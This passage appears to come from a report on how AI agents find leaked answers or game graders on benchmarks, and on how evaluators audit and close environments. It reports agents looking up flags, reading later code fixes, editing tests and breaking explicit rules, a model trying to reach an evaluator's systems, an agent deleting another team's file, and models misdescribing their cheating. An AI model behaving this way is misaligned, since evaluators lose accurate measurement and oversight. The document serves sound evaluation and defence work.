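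Published logs also let outsiders check for contamination. Han and colleagues released all their experiment logs for this reason, even though they warn that shared logs can shorten a benchmark's life. Kapoor and Stroebl shared logs containing 2.5 billion tokens, the small units of text that language models process. An evaluator who wants to reuse private questions could instead let a few trusted auditors read the logs.

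The source material for a private question may still be online, like the published case reports in a clinical genomics example from Angulo and colleagues. A test of search ability needs its source material to be online, because otherwise agents couldn't find the answers.

### When is finding the answer cheating?

BrowseComp asks agents to find things on the web, so an agent that finds a page listing the benchmark's answers has, in one sense, done what it was asked. Whether this should count as a success depends on what the score is used for.

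One argument for counting an answer found this way is that people who ask a search agent a question want a correct answer and seldom care which website it came from. If the score should predict how often they will get one, and the evaluator gave the agent access to the open web, then the agent has shown a useful skill. Checking whether somebody has already answered a question is also good research practice, and an agent that refused to do so would waste its user's time. Even *Glasseek* accepts that relying on benchmark pages may be fine in everyday use.

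The argument against counting an answer found this way is that people use a test to predict how an agent will do on other questions. A page that pairs a BrowseComp question with its answer exists only because somebody wrote that question for a test, and a user's question will usually have no such page. Finding the page therefore raises the agent's score without making the agent more useful to users.

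On both arguments, a score should predict performance in real use. They differ on whether the questions people ask in real use will already have answers online. In the PetFinder contest they clearly would not. A shelter wants to know how soon an animal will be adopted before it happens, so a program that looks up past adoptions cannot help. The social network contest is less clear. Anyone who only wanted to know which Flickr users were linked would do best to look on Flickr, but the contest's purpose was to improve methods for predicting links.

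Angulo and colleagues propose as a general rule that access to an answer is contamination only if it lets the system earn its score without using the ability the score is supposed to show. An evaluator therefore has to specify that ability before deciding what counts as a leak.

A simpler rule would be to ask whether the page would exist if nobody had made the benchmark. This is close to Han and colleagues' definition of search-time contamination. The rule works well for BrowseComp, where it lets an agent use an encyclopaedia article that contains the answer but not a copy of the dataset.

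The simpler rule fails for MedQA. Revision sites publish licensing exam questions to help medical students, and would do so even if the benchmark did not exist. Wang and colleagues still count these pages as leaks, which is right if the score is meant to show clinical reasoning, because a doctor can't look up a published answer for a real patient.

Their test of an agent called Valyu is harder to judge. Valyu searches selected sources, including the medical research database PubMed, instead of the general web. Valyu found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions. The researchers then tried PubMedQA, whose yes, no or maybe questions come from PubMed abstracts. They found leaks for 65 of 100 questions according to the paper's appendix, but 78% according to its main text.

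A doctor who asked Valyu one of these questions would want it to find the relevant article. If the score is meant to measure whether an agent can find published research and report it correctly, Valyu did the task. However, PubMedQA also tests whether an agent can interpret quantitative results and compare groups of patients. An agent that copies the article's conclusion has not shown that it can do either.

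Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on benchmarks designed for finding information, such as BrowseComp, instead of HLE or SimpleQA, which were not designed to test search. But BrowseComp's answers have since leaked as well. Evaluators who use it could publish two scores, one with the open web and one with known copies of the benchmark blocked. For Agents-A1 these would be 63.4% and 58.3%, and the second is the better estimate of how it would do on a question nobody has posted online.

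## Coding agents that find the answer in the test environment

A coding benchmark's answers can leak even if nobody has posted the benchmark online. Many coding and security benchmarks reuse problems that somebody has already solved, and the agent may still be able to find the original solution after the test makers have hidden their own copy.

### How a solved problem carries its solution

Test makers like past bugs because they are realistic and come with a known fix, which makes automatic scoring possible. But the fix also exists outside the benchmark, as it did for the calendar bug.

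Agents can also find answers in stray files. Test makers need a working solution to check that a task is possible, and they may leave part of it behind. CAISI discovered that agents had found a puzzle's answer in a configuration file on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles.

Cybench's puzzles come from capture-the-flag contests, in which people break into a deliberately vulnerable program or examine files to recover a secret string called the flag. After a contest, competitors and organisers often publish walkthroughs, some of which include the flag. An agent that finds one can submit the flag without understanding the puzzle.

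Agents often need the same access for legitimate work. CAISI used to run SWE-bench Verified with an internet connection so that agents could install the software a task required. That connection also let them download a later version of the code they were supposed to repair.

### CAISI's audit

In late 2025 CAISI searched the records of its past evaluations. The table combines task counts from NIST with rates from Hamin and Edelman, who describe the rates as lower bounds.

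| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agents did | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found a flag or walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Read a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passed the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | 15 | Caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

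The first two rows list cases of leaked answers, and the last two list cases where agents gamed the grader. CVE-Bench asks agents to attack a server through a known security flaw. Several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, so repairing those tasks would probably remove much of the problem.

The models differed in ways the averages don't show. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 accounted for both lookups and its o4-mini for all five solutions that merely satisfied the tests. Each model attempted 498 tasks, so their individual rates were 0.4% and 1.0%. On Cybench, GPT-5 succeeded through a lookup three times and o3 did once, but no other model did.

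Attempts were far more common than successes. Every model tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess was right. On CVE-Bench, some models edited their local copy of the program they were attacking, which did nothing to the real target. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files at least once. The edits didn't help, because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading.

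### Dreadnode's much higher figures

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found far more cheating on Cybench. The researchers, who work for the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models from seven providers the benchmark's 23 medium-difficulty puzzles. Each model attempted every puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The researchers audited every run but left Grok 4.20's 23 runs under one set of instructions out of the analysis, because the model had mostly stopped without doing anything.

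When the instructions did not mention cheating, agents attempted it in 33.0% of runs, and 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but models solved only 26.1% of the puzzles without any sign of cheating. Every model cheated except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which passed none of the puzzles.

Counting only clean solutions changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 puzzles, but GPT-5.5 solved 15 of them cleanly, while Opus 4.8 solved only 8 cleanly.

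The clean rate can also understate a model's ability, since an agent that looks up an answer might have solved the puzzle without it. When the researchers told Opus 4.8 not to cheat, it solved 20 puzzles cleanly, more than any other model. Across all the models, the same instruction raised the average clean rate from 26.1% to 36.0%. This suggests that models could have solved many of the puzzles they cheated on, and that their real ability was closer to 36% than to 26%.

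### Why the estimates differ

CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, whereas Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes were 15.4% of its 506 runs without a rule, still about 50 times CAISI's figure.

The two teams also counted cheating differently. CAISI counted a run only if cheating led directly to the solution. Dreadnode counted any pass in which the agent had tried to cheat, for example by searching for a walkthrough of that puzzle. An agent that searched, found nothing and then solved the puzzle itself would appear in Dreadnode's total but not in CAISI's. Stein, Brown and others looked for successful cheating in an earlier audit, which Kouremetis and colleagues cite, and found it in 16 of 464 Cybench passes (3.4%).

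The models and tools had also changed. CAISI's records came from models such as GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5, and only o3 and GPT-5 had succeeded by looking up answers. Dreadnode tested mostly newer models and gave them dedicated tools for searching and reading the web, whereas CAISI's agents had to reach the web through general programming tools. A search tool makes it easier to look up answers, and an agent that is given one may also assume it is allowed to use it.

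Dreadnode suggests that other evaluators' standard instructions may already have discouraged some cheating. That cannot explain the gap with CAISI, because NIST says CAISI's instructions for Cybench did not prohibit looking up flags or walkthroughs either.

Dreadnode ran the tests on its own commercial platform and, as a security company, may benefit if customers worry about unreliable benchmarks. But it published the instructions it used and the results for each model, so readers can check its arithmetic. Applying CAISI's criteria to Dreadnode's transcripts could show how much of the gap comes from the method of counting.

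### Rules and barriers

In its main experiment, Dreadnode tested whether instructions could stop the cheating. The standard instruction was to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test's files. The severe version included a list of prohibited actions, a notice that the evaluation was monitored, and a threat of automatic failure.

| | No rule | Standard rule | Severe warning |
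|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |
| Puzzles solved cleanly | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Runs with web lookups | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs that probed the test environment | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The instructions took almost no effort to add and prevented most of the cheating, but eight models still got at least one pass by cheating under the severe warning. In seven runs the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Web lookups fell by 84%, but attempts to find the answer in the test environment did not fall. Seven models that had never probed the environment without a rule did so under the severe warning. The researchers suggest that the warning redirected some cheating, although the total number of runs with such probing rose by only five.

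Results for individual models are much less certain, because each model attempted each puzzle only once per instruction. When the researchers compared pairs of runs without cheating, the outcomes differed 18.9% of the time. They therefore advise against treating a difference of four puzzles or fewer as meaningful. In the company's blog post on the study, Kouremetis (2026) wrote that the warnings had made four models cheat more, but according to the full paper, such increases are indistinguishable from chance.

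A severe warning may also discourage legitimate work. Opus 4.8 solved 20 puzzles cleanly under the standard rule but 14 under the severe warning. With 22 models tested, a drop this large in one of them could be chance. But CAISI has found that its rules were sometimes too broad. It had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up any information about a vulnerability beyond what they were given, even though human researchers would normally download the affected program's source code and study it. The new rule allows this and prohibits only looking up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it.

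These instructions are rules, which work only if the agent follows them. A barrier makes the prohibited action impossible or useless, whatever the agent decides. For example, SWE-bench Verified restores the original tests before grading, so any edits an agent makes to its copy don't affect the score. Deleting the later version history and cutting the network connection are also barriers.

AISI's hacking exercises have explicit rules, but *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that five models, each given 475 runs, attempted to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of them. In a separate exercise, which AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

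Barriers can also block legitimate work. On security puzzles, CAISI's agents used the web to read software documentation and to consult a public database of factorised numbers, and CAISI considers both uses legitimate. CAISI therefore lets agents in its security evaluations install packages and visit a list of approved sites. An agent might still find an answer on an approved site, so the evaluator also needs a rule against this and a way to detect violations.

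If the evaluator does not enforce a rule, agents that break it can outscore agents that follow it. CAISI recommends discarding runs that break the rules or, if there are many, adding an automatic check that marks them as failures.

### Cheating rates for current models

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of 20 models on 25 private scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

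*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan ran each scenario variant five times, and the uncertainty is large. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models may be partly luck, but the gap between them and the two worst models is far too large to be explained that way.

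The test also covers behavior other than using leaked answers. In one scenario, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. A model that rarely misbehaves on such tasks might still look up the flag of an old security puzzle. Dreadnode's study didn't test any of the models above, so comparing the two sets of results can't show whether models have become more honest. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

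### How a transcript audit works

Evaluators find most of these cases by reading transcripts. Dreadnode's transcripts averaged about 111 messages each, or roughly 168,000 messages in total, too many for a small team to read closely. Both Dreadnode and CAISI therefore used language models for the first reading.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models review each transcript. Each model also gets the run's score, the intended solution, a list of the kinds of cheating known on that benchmark, and examples of what does and does not count. It reports any cheating it finds, explains its judgment, cites the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counts a case if the average confidence is at least 5, so scores of 8, 3 and 2 would not count, even though one reviewer was fairly sure.

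The reviewing models judged transcripts much better when they had the intended solution. Security puzzles hide flags in many unusual places, so without the solution the models often mistook a legitimate discovery for a shortcut. They also had trouble telling from the transcript alone whether the agent had succeeded.

People check the models' work and improve their instructions. CAISI first had the models flag too much, such as every use of the internet, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will not see a case that isn't flagged. Its staff then read the flagged passages and refined the list. Disagreements among the three models often came from an unclear rule. The staff also confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported.

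Dreadnode used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check transcripts for cheating, and found that it missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. The researchers added a program that searches for suspicious patterns, such as the name of a hacking contest in a web query. The model then reconsidered any passage that the program had flagged and it had not, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 22 models tested, and had the second-lowest rate of attempted cheating. It may have judged its own transcripts too leniently, although the program and the human review would have limited the effect.

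A transcript audit misses answers that the model memorised in training, because recalling them leaves no visible step. An agent's own account is also poor evidence. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, they called them wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the attempts, so an auditor has to look at what the agent did.

Even an agent's actions can look innocent. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a speed test that used the same inputs for a warm-up and for the timed run, so a program that stored its earlier results appeared very fast. Storing results is ordinary good programming, and a reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing the program with how the test worked.

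Evaluators can avoid these limits by designing a task that no agent can pass honestly. In ImpossibleBench, which Kouremetis and colleagues cite, the tests contradict the task's description, so any pass must come from a shortcut and nobody needs to interpret a transcript. Stricter instructions cut cheating on the benchmark from over 85% to as little as 1%. The method measures a model's tendency to cheat, but evaluators can't use it to determine which passes on an ordinary benchmark are genuine.

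### Protocol validity

An audit also needs a standard for deciding which shortcuts matter. Shao and colleagues call theirs protocol validity, which a benchmark has if an agent can succeed only by using the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The protocol includes everything that affects the score, such as the files an agent can read, its tools, the feedback it gets and how the scorer works.

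Their audit method, HackDetect, uses a language model to check a finished run for three things:

1. The test made a shortcut available, such as a solution file that the agent could read.
2. The agent used the shortcut.
3. The scorer gave credit for the result, so the score overstates the agent's ability.

HackDetect does not count a score as misleading if the agent opens a hidden solution file but nothing from it reaches the submission. A score can also mislead when the agent has done nothing wrong. On one benchmark, a fault in the scorer gave an empty submission full marks.

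Where possible, the researchers also measure the inflation as G = S_exploit − S_intended, the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. An agent that scores 0.9 with a leaked file and 0.4 without it has a G of 0.5. In five cases with a suitable comparison, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These were selected cases, and one was a test the researchers built themselves, so the range is not an estimate of typical inflation.

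Researchers applied HackDetect to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and found problems in 431, or 18%. More than three-quarters of those came from Frontier Science, a set of research questions on which agents often found the paper a question was based on and copied its solution. Outside Frontier Science, the rate was 5.3%. Neither rate describes agent benchmarks in general, because the researchers selected runs that already looked suspicious for five of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and audited only passing runs for Frontier Science.

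Most of the researchers work at Tencent, and the audit included several of the company's internal test suites, which had only three positive runs out of 981. Private tasks should leak less than public ones, but the result would be more convincing if an outside team reproduced it.

To check HackDetect's accuracy, people labelled 53 of the Frontier Science runs by hand. When HackDetect reported copying, it was right 94% of the time, but it found only 76% of the cases that people had found. Its results matched the human labels on all 21 runs from another benchmark, including runs in which an agent had read a hidden file without using it.

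### Finding flaws before the agents do

A transcript audit can find a flaw only after some agent has exploited it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that test makers should look for flaws before they release a benchmark. The paper sorts the flaws behind past incidents into eight classes, including answers that ship with the test, poor separation between the agent and the scorer, and scorers that rely on output the agent could have changed.

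They used these to write a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. The calendar benchmark's makers would need to ask whether the agent can reach the repaired function, whether it can change anything the scorer relies on, and whether it has more access than the task needs. To satisfy the last group of questions, the makers would also need to attack their own benchmark before release.

Because working through the list by hand is slow, the team also built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for flaws and show that they can be exploited. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks.

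Those scores show what a determined attacker could do, while CAISI's and Dreadnode's audits show what agents did when asked to solve the task. If a benchmark has a serious flaw that no ordinary agent has used yet, its past scores may be sound, but a more capable model might find the flaw later.

BenchJack can also propose repairs and attack the benchmark again. On four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, this cut the share of tasks it could exploit from nearly 100% to under 10%. Within three rounds, it could no longer exploit two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. However, the same system found the flaws and tested the repairs, so a different attacker might still find ways to exploit the benchmarks.

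### Reading the repair and writing one's own

The hardest cases to judge are when an agent learns from the answer without copying it. In one SWE-bench Verified run, o3 said it would download the project's later fix for "a lesson". Suppose an agent does the same with the calendar bug, reading the fixed function and then writing a different one that passes all three tests.

There is a reasonable case for accepting the result. Programmers learn by reading other people's code, and an agent that understands a fix well enough to write its own has shown more skill than one that copies it. If the task were to adapt a fix from a new version of the library for users of an old one, the agent would have to read the new version.

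But the benchmark task is to repair a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Although an agent that reads the later version may still write original code, somebody else has already done the work that required judgment, which was finding the fault and choosing between the two date conventions that the bug report leaves open.

CAISI counted reading a later version as cheating when it led to a successful solution. CAISI judges cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether o3 treated this as allowed.

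If the agent read the existing repair before writing its own, the answer to all three of HackDetect's questions is yes. The repair was available, the agent used it, and the scorer gave credit. If the agent looked at the repair only after finishing its code and then changed nothing, the score would still be valid. The transcript usually shows the order of events, but it cannot show how much an agent took from something it read halfway through.

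Some cases fall in between. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in a project's history, including one to tests related to the bug it was fixing, but CAISI found no case where it had seen the official fix. Such changes might or might not contain a useful hint.

The evaluator can remove the later version and rerun the task several times. If the agent passes eight of ten runs with access and seven without, the later version probably made little difference. If it passes eight with access and two without, most of its success came from the later version.

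## Running the agent in a closed environment

In a closed environment, the evaluator cuts the agent off from everything and puts back only what the task needs, because deleting one leftover solution may leave others in place. In the strictest version, the entrant submits a program, the organiser runs it on a machine that holds the hidden data but has no internet access, and the organiser returns only a score. Entrants see neither the questions nor the answers, so they have nothing to look up, whereas entrants to most evaluation servers can read the questions.

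### Contests that collect programs

SQuAD, the reading-comprehension test, has used this design since 2016. Its makers at Stanford University ran it on CodaLab, a website that executes research code and records what it ran. Entrants uploaded a program and ran it on public questions to show that it worked. The Stanford team then ran it on the hidden test file and published the share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer and a measure of how much their words overlapped.

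Medical researchers adopted the design because hospitals cannot publish their patients' records. In the DREAM challenges, a series of open contests in biology and medicine, the organisers instead send the entrants' programs to the data, an approach known as "model to data". In the Digital Mammography challenge, which began in 2016, teams had to predict from breast X-rays whether a woman would receive a cancer diagnosis within a year. Each team packed its program into a container, a bundle of software that runs the same way on any machine. The organisers ran the containers on about 144,000 US examinations, and teams could also train their models on this data without seeing the images.

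The organisers then ran the best programs on about 167,000 examinations from Sweden. Schaffter and colleagues published the results in 2020. When the top program was set to catch as many cancers as the radiologists did, it correctly cleared 66% of the healthy US women, while the radiologists cleared 90.5%. As the Swedish test shows, an organiser who collects programs can run them again on new data without asking the entrants for anything, whereas a file of answers fits only one set of questions.

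Kaggle routinely uses this method in its code contests. An entrant writes a notebook (a document containing runnable code), tests it on a small sample file, and submits it. Kaggle then runs the notebook again with the internet switched off and the hidden test file in place of the sample, so any model the notebook needs must already be attached.

### What a score can carry out

The program can read the hidden questions even though its author cannot, and it can leak a little information about them through its score. Suppose a program can reliably solve 20 of 50 hidden problems. By getting some of them wrong on purpose, it can produce any score from 0 to 20, so each submission can carry one of 21 messages, or about 4.4 bits of information. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so leaking a 300-character problem at one submission a day would take over two months. But a single submission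 could reveal a simple fact, such as whether more than ten of the problems involve geometry.

Error messages and running times can also reveal information about the test, so organisers have to restrict what entrants learn about a failed run. This makes debugging harder for honest entrants, because someone whose program crashes on one unusual question may never find out which question caused the crash.

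Scoring entries only once on a final set closes this channel for the contest, because entrants get no feedback from that set while they can still use it. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that tests AI systems on puzzles, did this in 2025. The live ranking on Kaggle used one hidden set, and the foundation scored entries once on a second, private set after the contest closed.

### Results from the latest contests

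The AI Mathematical Olympiad offers prizes for openly available models that solve competition problems with whole-number answers. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, the company's team submitted a model every evening during the second contest and waited five hours for its score on 50 problems. The team won in 2025 with 34 out of 50 on the final set. In the third contest, a system had reached an interim score of 38 out of 50 on the public ranking by 1 December 2025, according to a mathematics forum post by Deleted User 968128 (2025), *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*.

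ARC Prize runs contests on two of its tests. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into small video games without telling it the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that the top score a year later was 91.25%.

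| Contest | Limits on each run | Best score on the final hidden set |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mathematical Olympiad, second prize, 2025 | Four L4 graphics cards, 5 hours | 34 of 50 |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | Four L4 graphics cards, 12 hours | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 | Four L4 graphics cards, 12 hours | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics card, 9 hours | 72.56% |

The hardware for ARC-AGI-2 stayed the same and the set-up made web searches impossible, so the jump in scores came from better models and methods rather than extra computing power during the test.

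The limits also affect what the contests measure. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the two public rankings. Its model has 176 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At the usual 16 bits each, they would take up 352 gigabytes, but four L4 cards hold only 96. Frieder therefore removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. Some of the score reflects skill at fitting a large model onto small machines, a useful skill but not the reasoning ability that ARC-AGI is supposed to test.

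An agent can still run code, try things out and learn from the results without internet access. On ARC-AGI-2, the agents in this entry wrote and tested programs in separate workspaces. On ARC-AGI-3, they kept notes on confirmed rules and rejected guesses in their own files.

ARC Prize also requires entrants to publish their code before they receive their official private scores. Outsiders can then look for tricks and rerun the method on other puzzles.

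### Models that stay with their developer

The same rules exclude the leading commercial models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not give out the weights (the parameters) of their strongest models, because anyone who had them could run the model without paying. An evaluator can use these models only through an API, which sends each question to the developer's machines and returns the reply. The developer could keep the question and train a later model on it.

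Hiding the answer key does little to protect ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that people with no prior training can solve every task in it, so a developer who had kept the questions could pay someone to solve them.

ARC Prize tests commercial models on a separate set of puzzles, which it calls "semi-private" because it accepts that some of the material may leak over time. It never sends the companies that make these models the private set, which it uses to decide its contests, so the contest results remain sound even if the semi-private set leaks.

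Every evaluation exposes a semi-private set again. ARC Prize's *Results* lists models from nine developers between 7 October and 20 November 2026 alone. The foundation requires every provider it tests to sign a zero-retention agreement, promising not to store the questions. It also switches off web search, since a model could put part of a puzzle into a query. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

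To detect leaks, ARC Prize compares scores on the semi-private set with scores on public puzzles. Developers can train on the public puzzles, so models should do better on those. If the gap narrows, the semi-private set may have leaked. But the gap also narrows when models approach a perfect score on both sets, as they now have on ARC-AGI-2. In ARC-AGI-3, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so a leak would widen the gap.

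The foundation also uses this comparison to decide whether to accept an outside team's result. On ARC-AGI-2, the two scores must be within three percentage points of each other. If the 120 tasks in each set were random draws of equal average difficulty, an honest system that solves 90% of such tasks would fail this test about 44% of the time. Matching the sets more closely for difficulty would lower that rate, but a difference of four or five points is still weak evidence of cheating.

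ARC Prize runs each test once. Repeats would be expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of one result at $26,000, well above the $10,000 limit in the foundation's testing policy. With a single run on 120 tasks, the two-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra (95.8%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (93.8%) on ARC-AGI-2 amounts to two or three puzzles.

### A dispute over thirty days

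A zero-retention agreement works only while the developer will sign one. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept all prompts and outputs of its most capable class of models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that ARC Prize then declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

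Anthropic's rule was meant to detect misuse that shows up only across many requests, and the company said it never trains on business customers' data without permission. If so, the risk to the puzzles was small. But ARC Prize had no way to check what happened to the stored copies, and if it had made an exception for one developer, it would have had difficulty refusing the next.

The rule changed in September, after complaints from businesses. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until a new monitoring system was ready. That system stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. For a benchmark maker, this would be better than a promise to delete the data, because the benchmark maker would control the stored copy. ARC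 Prize now lists results for Fable 5.2.

Some data can still be kept under "zero retention". Willing advises customers to ask whether it covers logs, usage data and safety signals as well as prompts, and whether any person can see the content. A benchmark maker should ask the same questions. A log that recorded only the length of each prompt would be harmless, but a safety system that saved suspicious prompts in full could keep a copy of a hidden hacking puzzle.

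### Counting only the first run

An evaluator can also avoid relying on the developer's promise by counting a developer's score only the first time that developer receives the questions. Anything the developer keeps afterwards cannot help the model that has already taken the test. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, announced such a rule for its SEAL rankings in 2024.

A first-run rule uses up questions quickly. ARC Prize lists three versions of Google's Gemini 4 within five weeks, on 13 October and on 10 and 12 November 2026. Under that rule, at most one of them could have counted on any one set of questions, and Google's earlier models had probably used up that chance. An evaluator who wanted to follow a developer's progress would have to write a new set for each model and show that the sets were equally hard. ARC Prize instead limits each model to a single run and lets the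 same developer return with another model.

### Hardware enclaves

With an enclave, the developer would not have to see the questions and the evaluator would not have to see the weights. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it in the normal way. A test would run as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that loads a model, asks it the questions and reports a score. Both inspect its code.
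2. The processor loads the program into the enclave, computes a digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it inspected. If a single line had changed, the fingerprints would differ.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the program inside the enclave receives the keys.
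5. The program runs the test, releases the score and deletes everything else.

In 2024, Rajore and colleagues proposed enclaves for private benchmarks, along with purely cryptographic methods that need no special chip but are far slower for large models. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tested an enclave with AISI and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, a small public model, so it showed that the steps work but did not put a valuable model at risk. ARC Prize, by contrast, already uses semi-private sets and zero-retention agreements for its published scores.

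Both parties have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The machine's location also matters, because researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by attaching equipment to a computer's memory. A developer hosting the machine could try this to get the questions, and an evaluator hosting it could try to get the weights. A third party could host it instead, but then both would have to trust that party.

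A test in an enclave may also measure something other than the product people use. Anthropic's filters screened every prompt to Fable 5 and either refused the flagged ones or passed them to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when the weaker model answered the refused questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The parties would have to agree in advance whether to put the filters and the weaker model in the enclave too.

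For agents, the enclave must also contain their tools and the files they work on. This makes the agreed program much larger and harder to inspect, and a flaw in any of the tools might let the agent put hidden test questions into its output.

### Closing the environment around a coding task

An agent that repairs software needs tools as well as questions. Suppose the makers of the calendar benchmark cut the network connection and change nothing else. The agent may then fail because it cannot install the program that runs the tests, even though it knows how to fix the date bug, and its score would understate its ability.

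A local package mirror solves this. It is a server inside the closed environment that holds copies of the software packages an agent is likely to need. The makers have to freeze it at the date of the bug report, or it will include the newest release of the calendar library, which contains the repair. They should also check other packages that include a copy of the library.

The mirror contains only what its makers thought to include. A programmer at work might find an unusual package that makes the task easy, or read a discussion of a confusing error message. An agent in the closed environment can do neither, so the test provides little evidence of how well it would use such help.

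The project's history also needs trimming. Version-control software can keep the repair in other branches, in labelled releases and in data that no longer belongs to any branch, even after the repair is deleted from the main branch. It is safer to build a new copy that contains only the changes made before the bug report. Deleting the whole history would remove a legitimate tool, because programmers often look up when and why a faulty line was written, and the answer may show what behaviour was intended. Keeping the earlier history gives the agent almost everything a programmer would have had on the day of the report.

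Scoring should happen on a separate machine. When the agent finishes, the evaluator stops it, copies out only the source files it was allowed to change, adds them to a clean copy of the project and runs the hidden tests there. The agent never shares a machine with the tests, so it cannot read or edit them, and any program it left running stays on the old machine. However, the version of the calendar library in which any two dates count as equal would still pass, because the cheat is in the submitted files.

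This works well when the result is a few files, but less well when the task is to set up a web server or repair a damaged database, because the result is then the state of the whole machine. The evaluator can copy the entire machine, but the copy will include anything the agent has tampered with. Alternatively, the scorer can inspect the machine from outside, for example by sending requests to the web server, but will miss faults that those requests do not trigger.

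### Fixed collections for search agents

Search agents are harder to enclose because their task is to search. Wang and colleagues recommend isolated environments to prevent search-time contamination, but they also report that the score of xAI's Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 25.4% to 38.6% when it could use the web. Even if leaked answers account for part of that rise, an offline test would measure a different and probably weaker system than the one people use.

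As a compromise, the evaluator can save a large, fixed collection of web pages and give the agent a search tool that covers only those pages. BrowseComp-Plus, which Chen, Ma and colleagues published in 2025, does this for 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. Its roughly 100,000 documents include pages that people have checked for the evidence needed to answer each question, and others that look relevant but do not help. The makers of the collection can leave out every page that pairs a question with its answer.

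Because the pages never change, researchers can also test the search tool and the agent separately. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a search tool that matches keywords and 70.1% with one that compares meanings. On the live web, a difference like this could come from a change in the search engine or from a page that disappeared between tests.

The collection has only about 120 documents per question, whereas the real web has billions of pages. An agent that would get lost among advertisements, copied articles and out-of-date pages may do well here, and it doesn't have to handle login forms or broken links. It can't answer questions about recent events unless someone adds new pages. An agent that could find a good source on the real web gets no benefit from that skill if the makers did not save the source.

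TREC's fixed collections have the same drawbacks, but TREC's assessors read what the systems found. BrowseComp-Plus instead has set answers, and its questions have been public since 2025, so the newest models may have memorized some of the answers in training.

### What isolation leaves open

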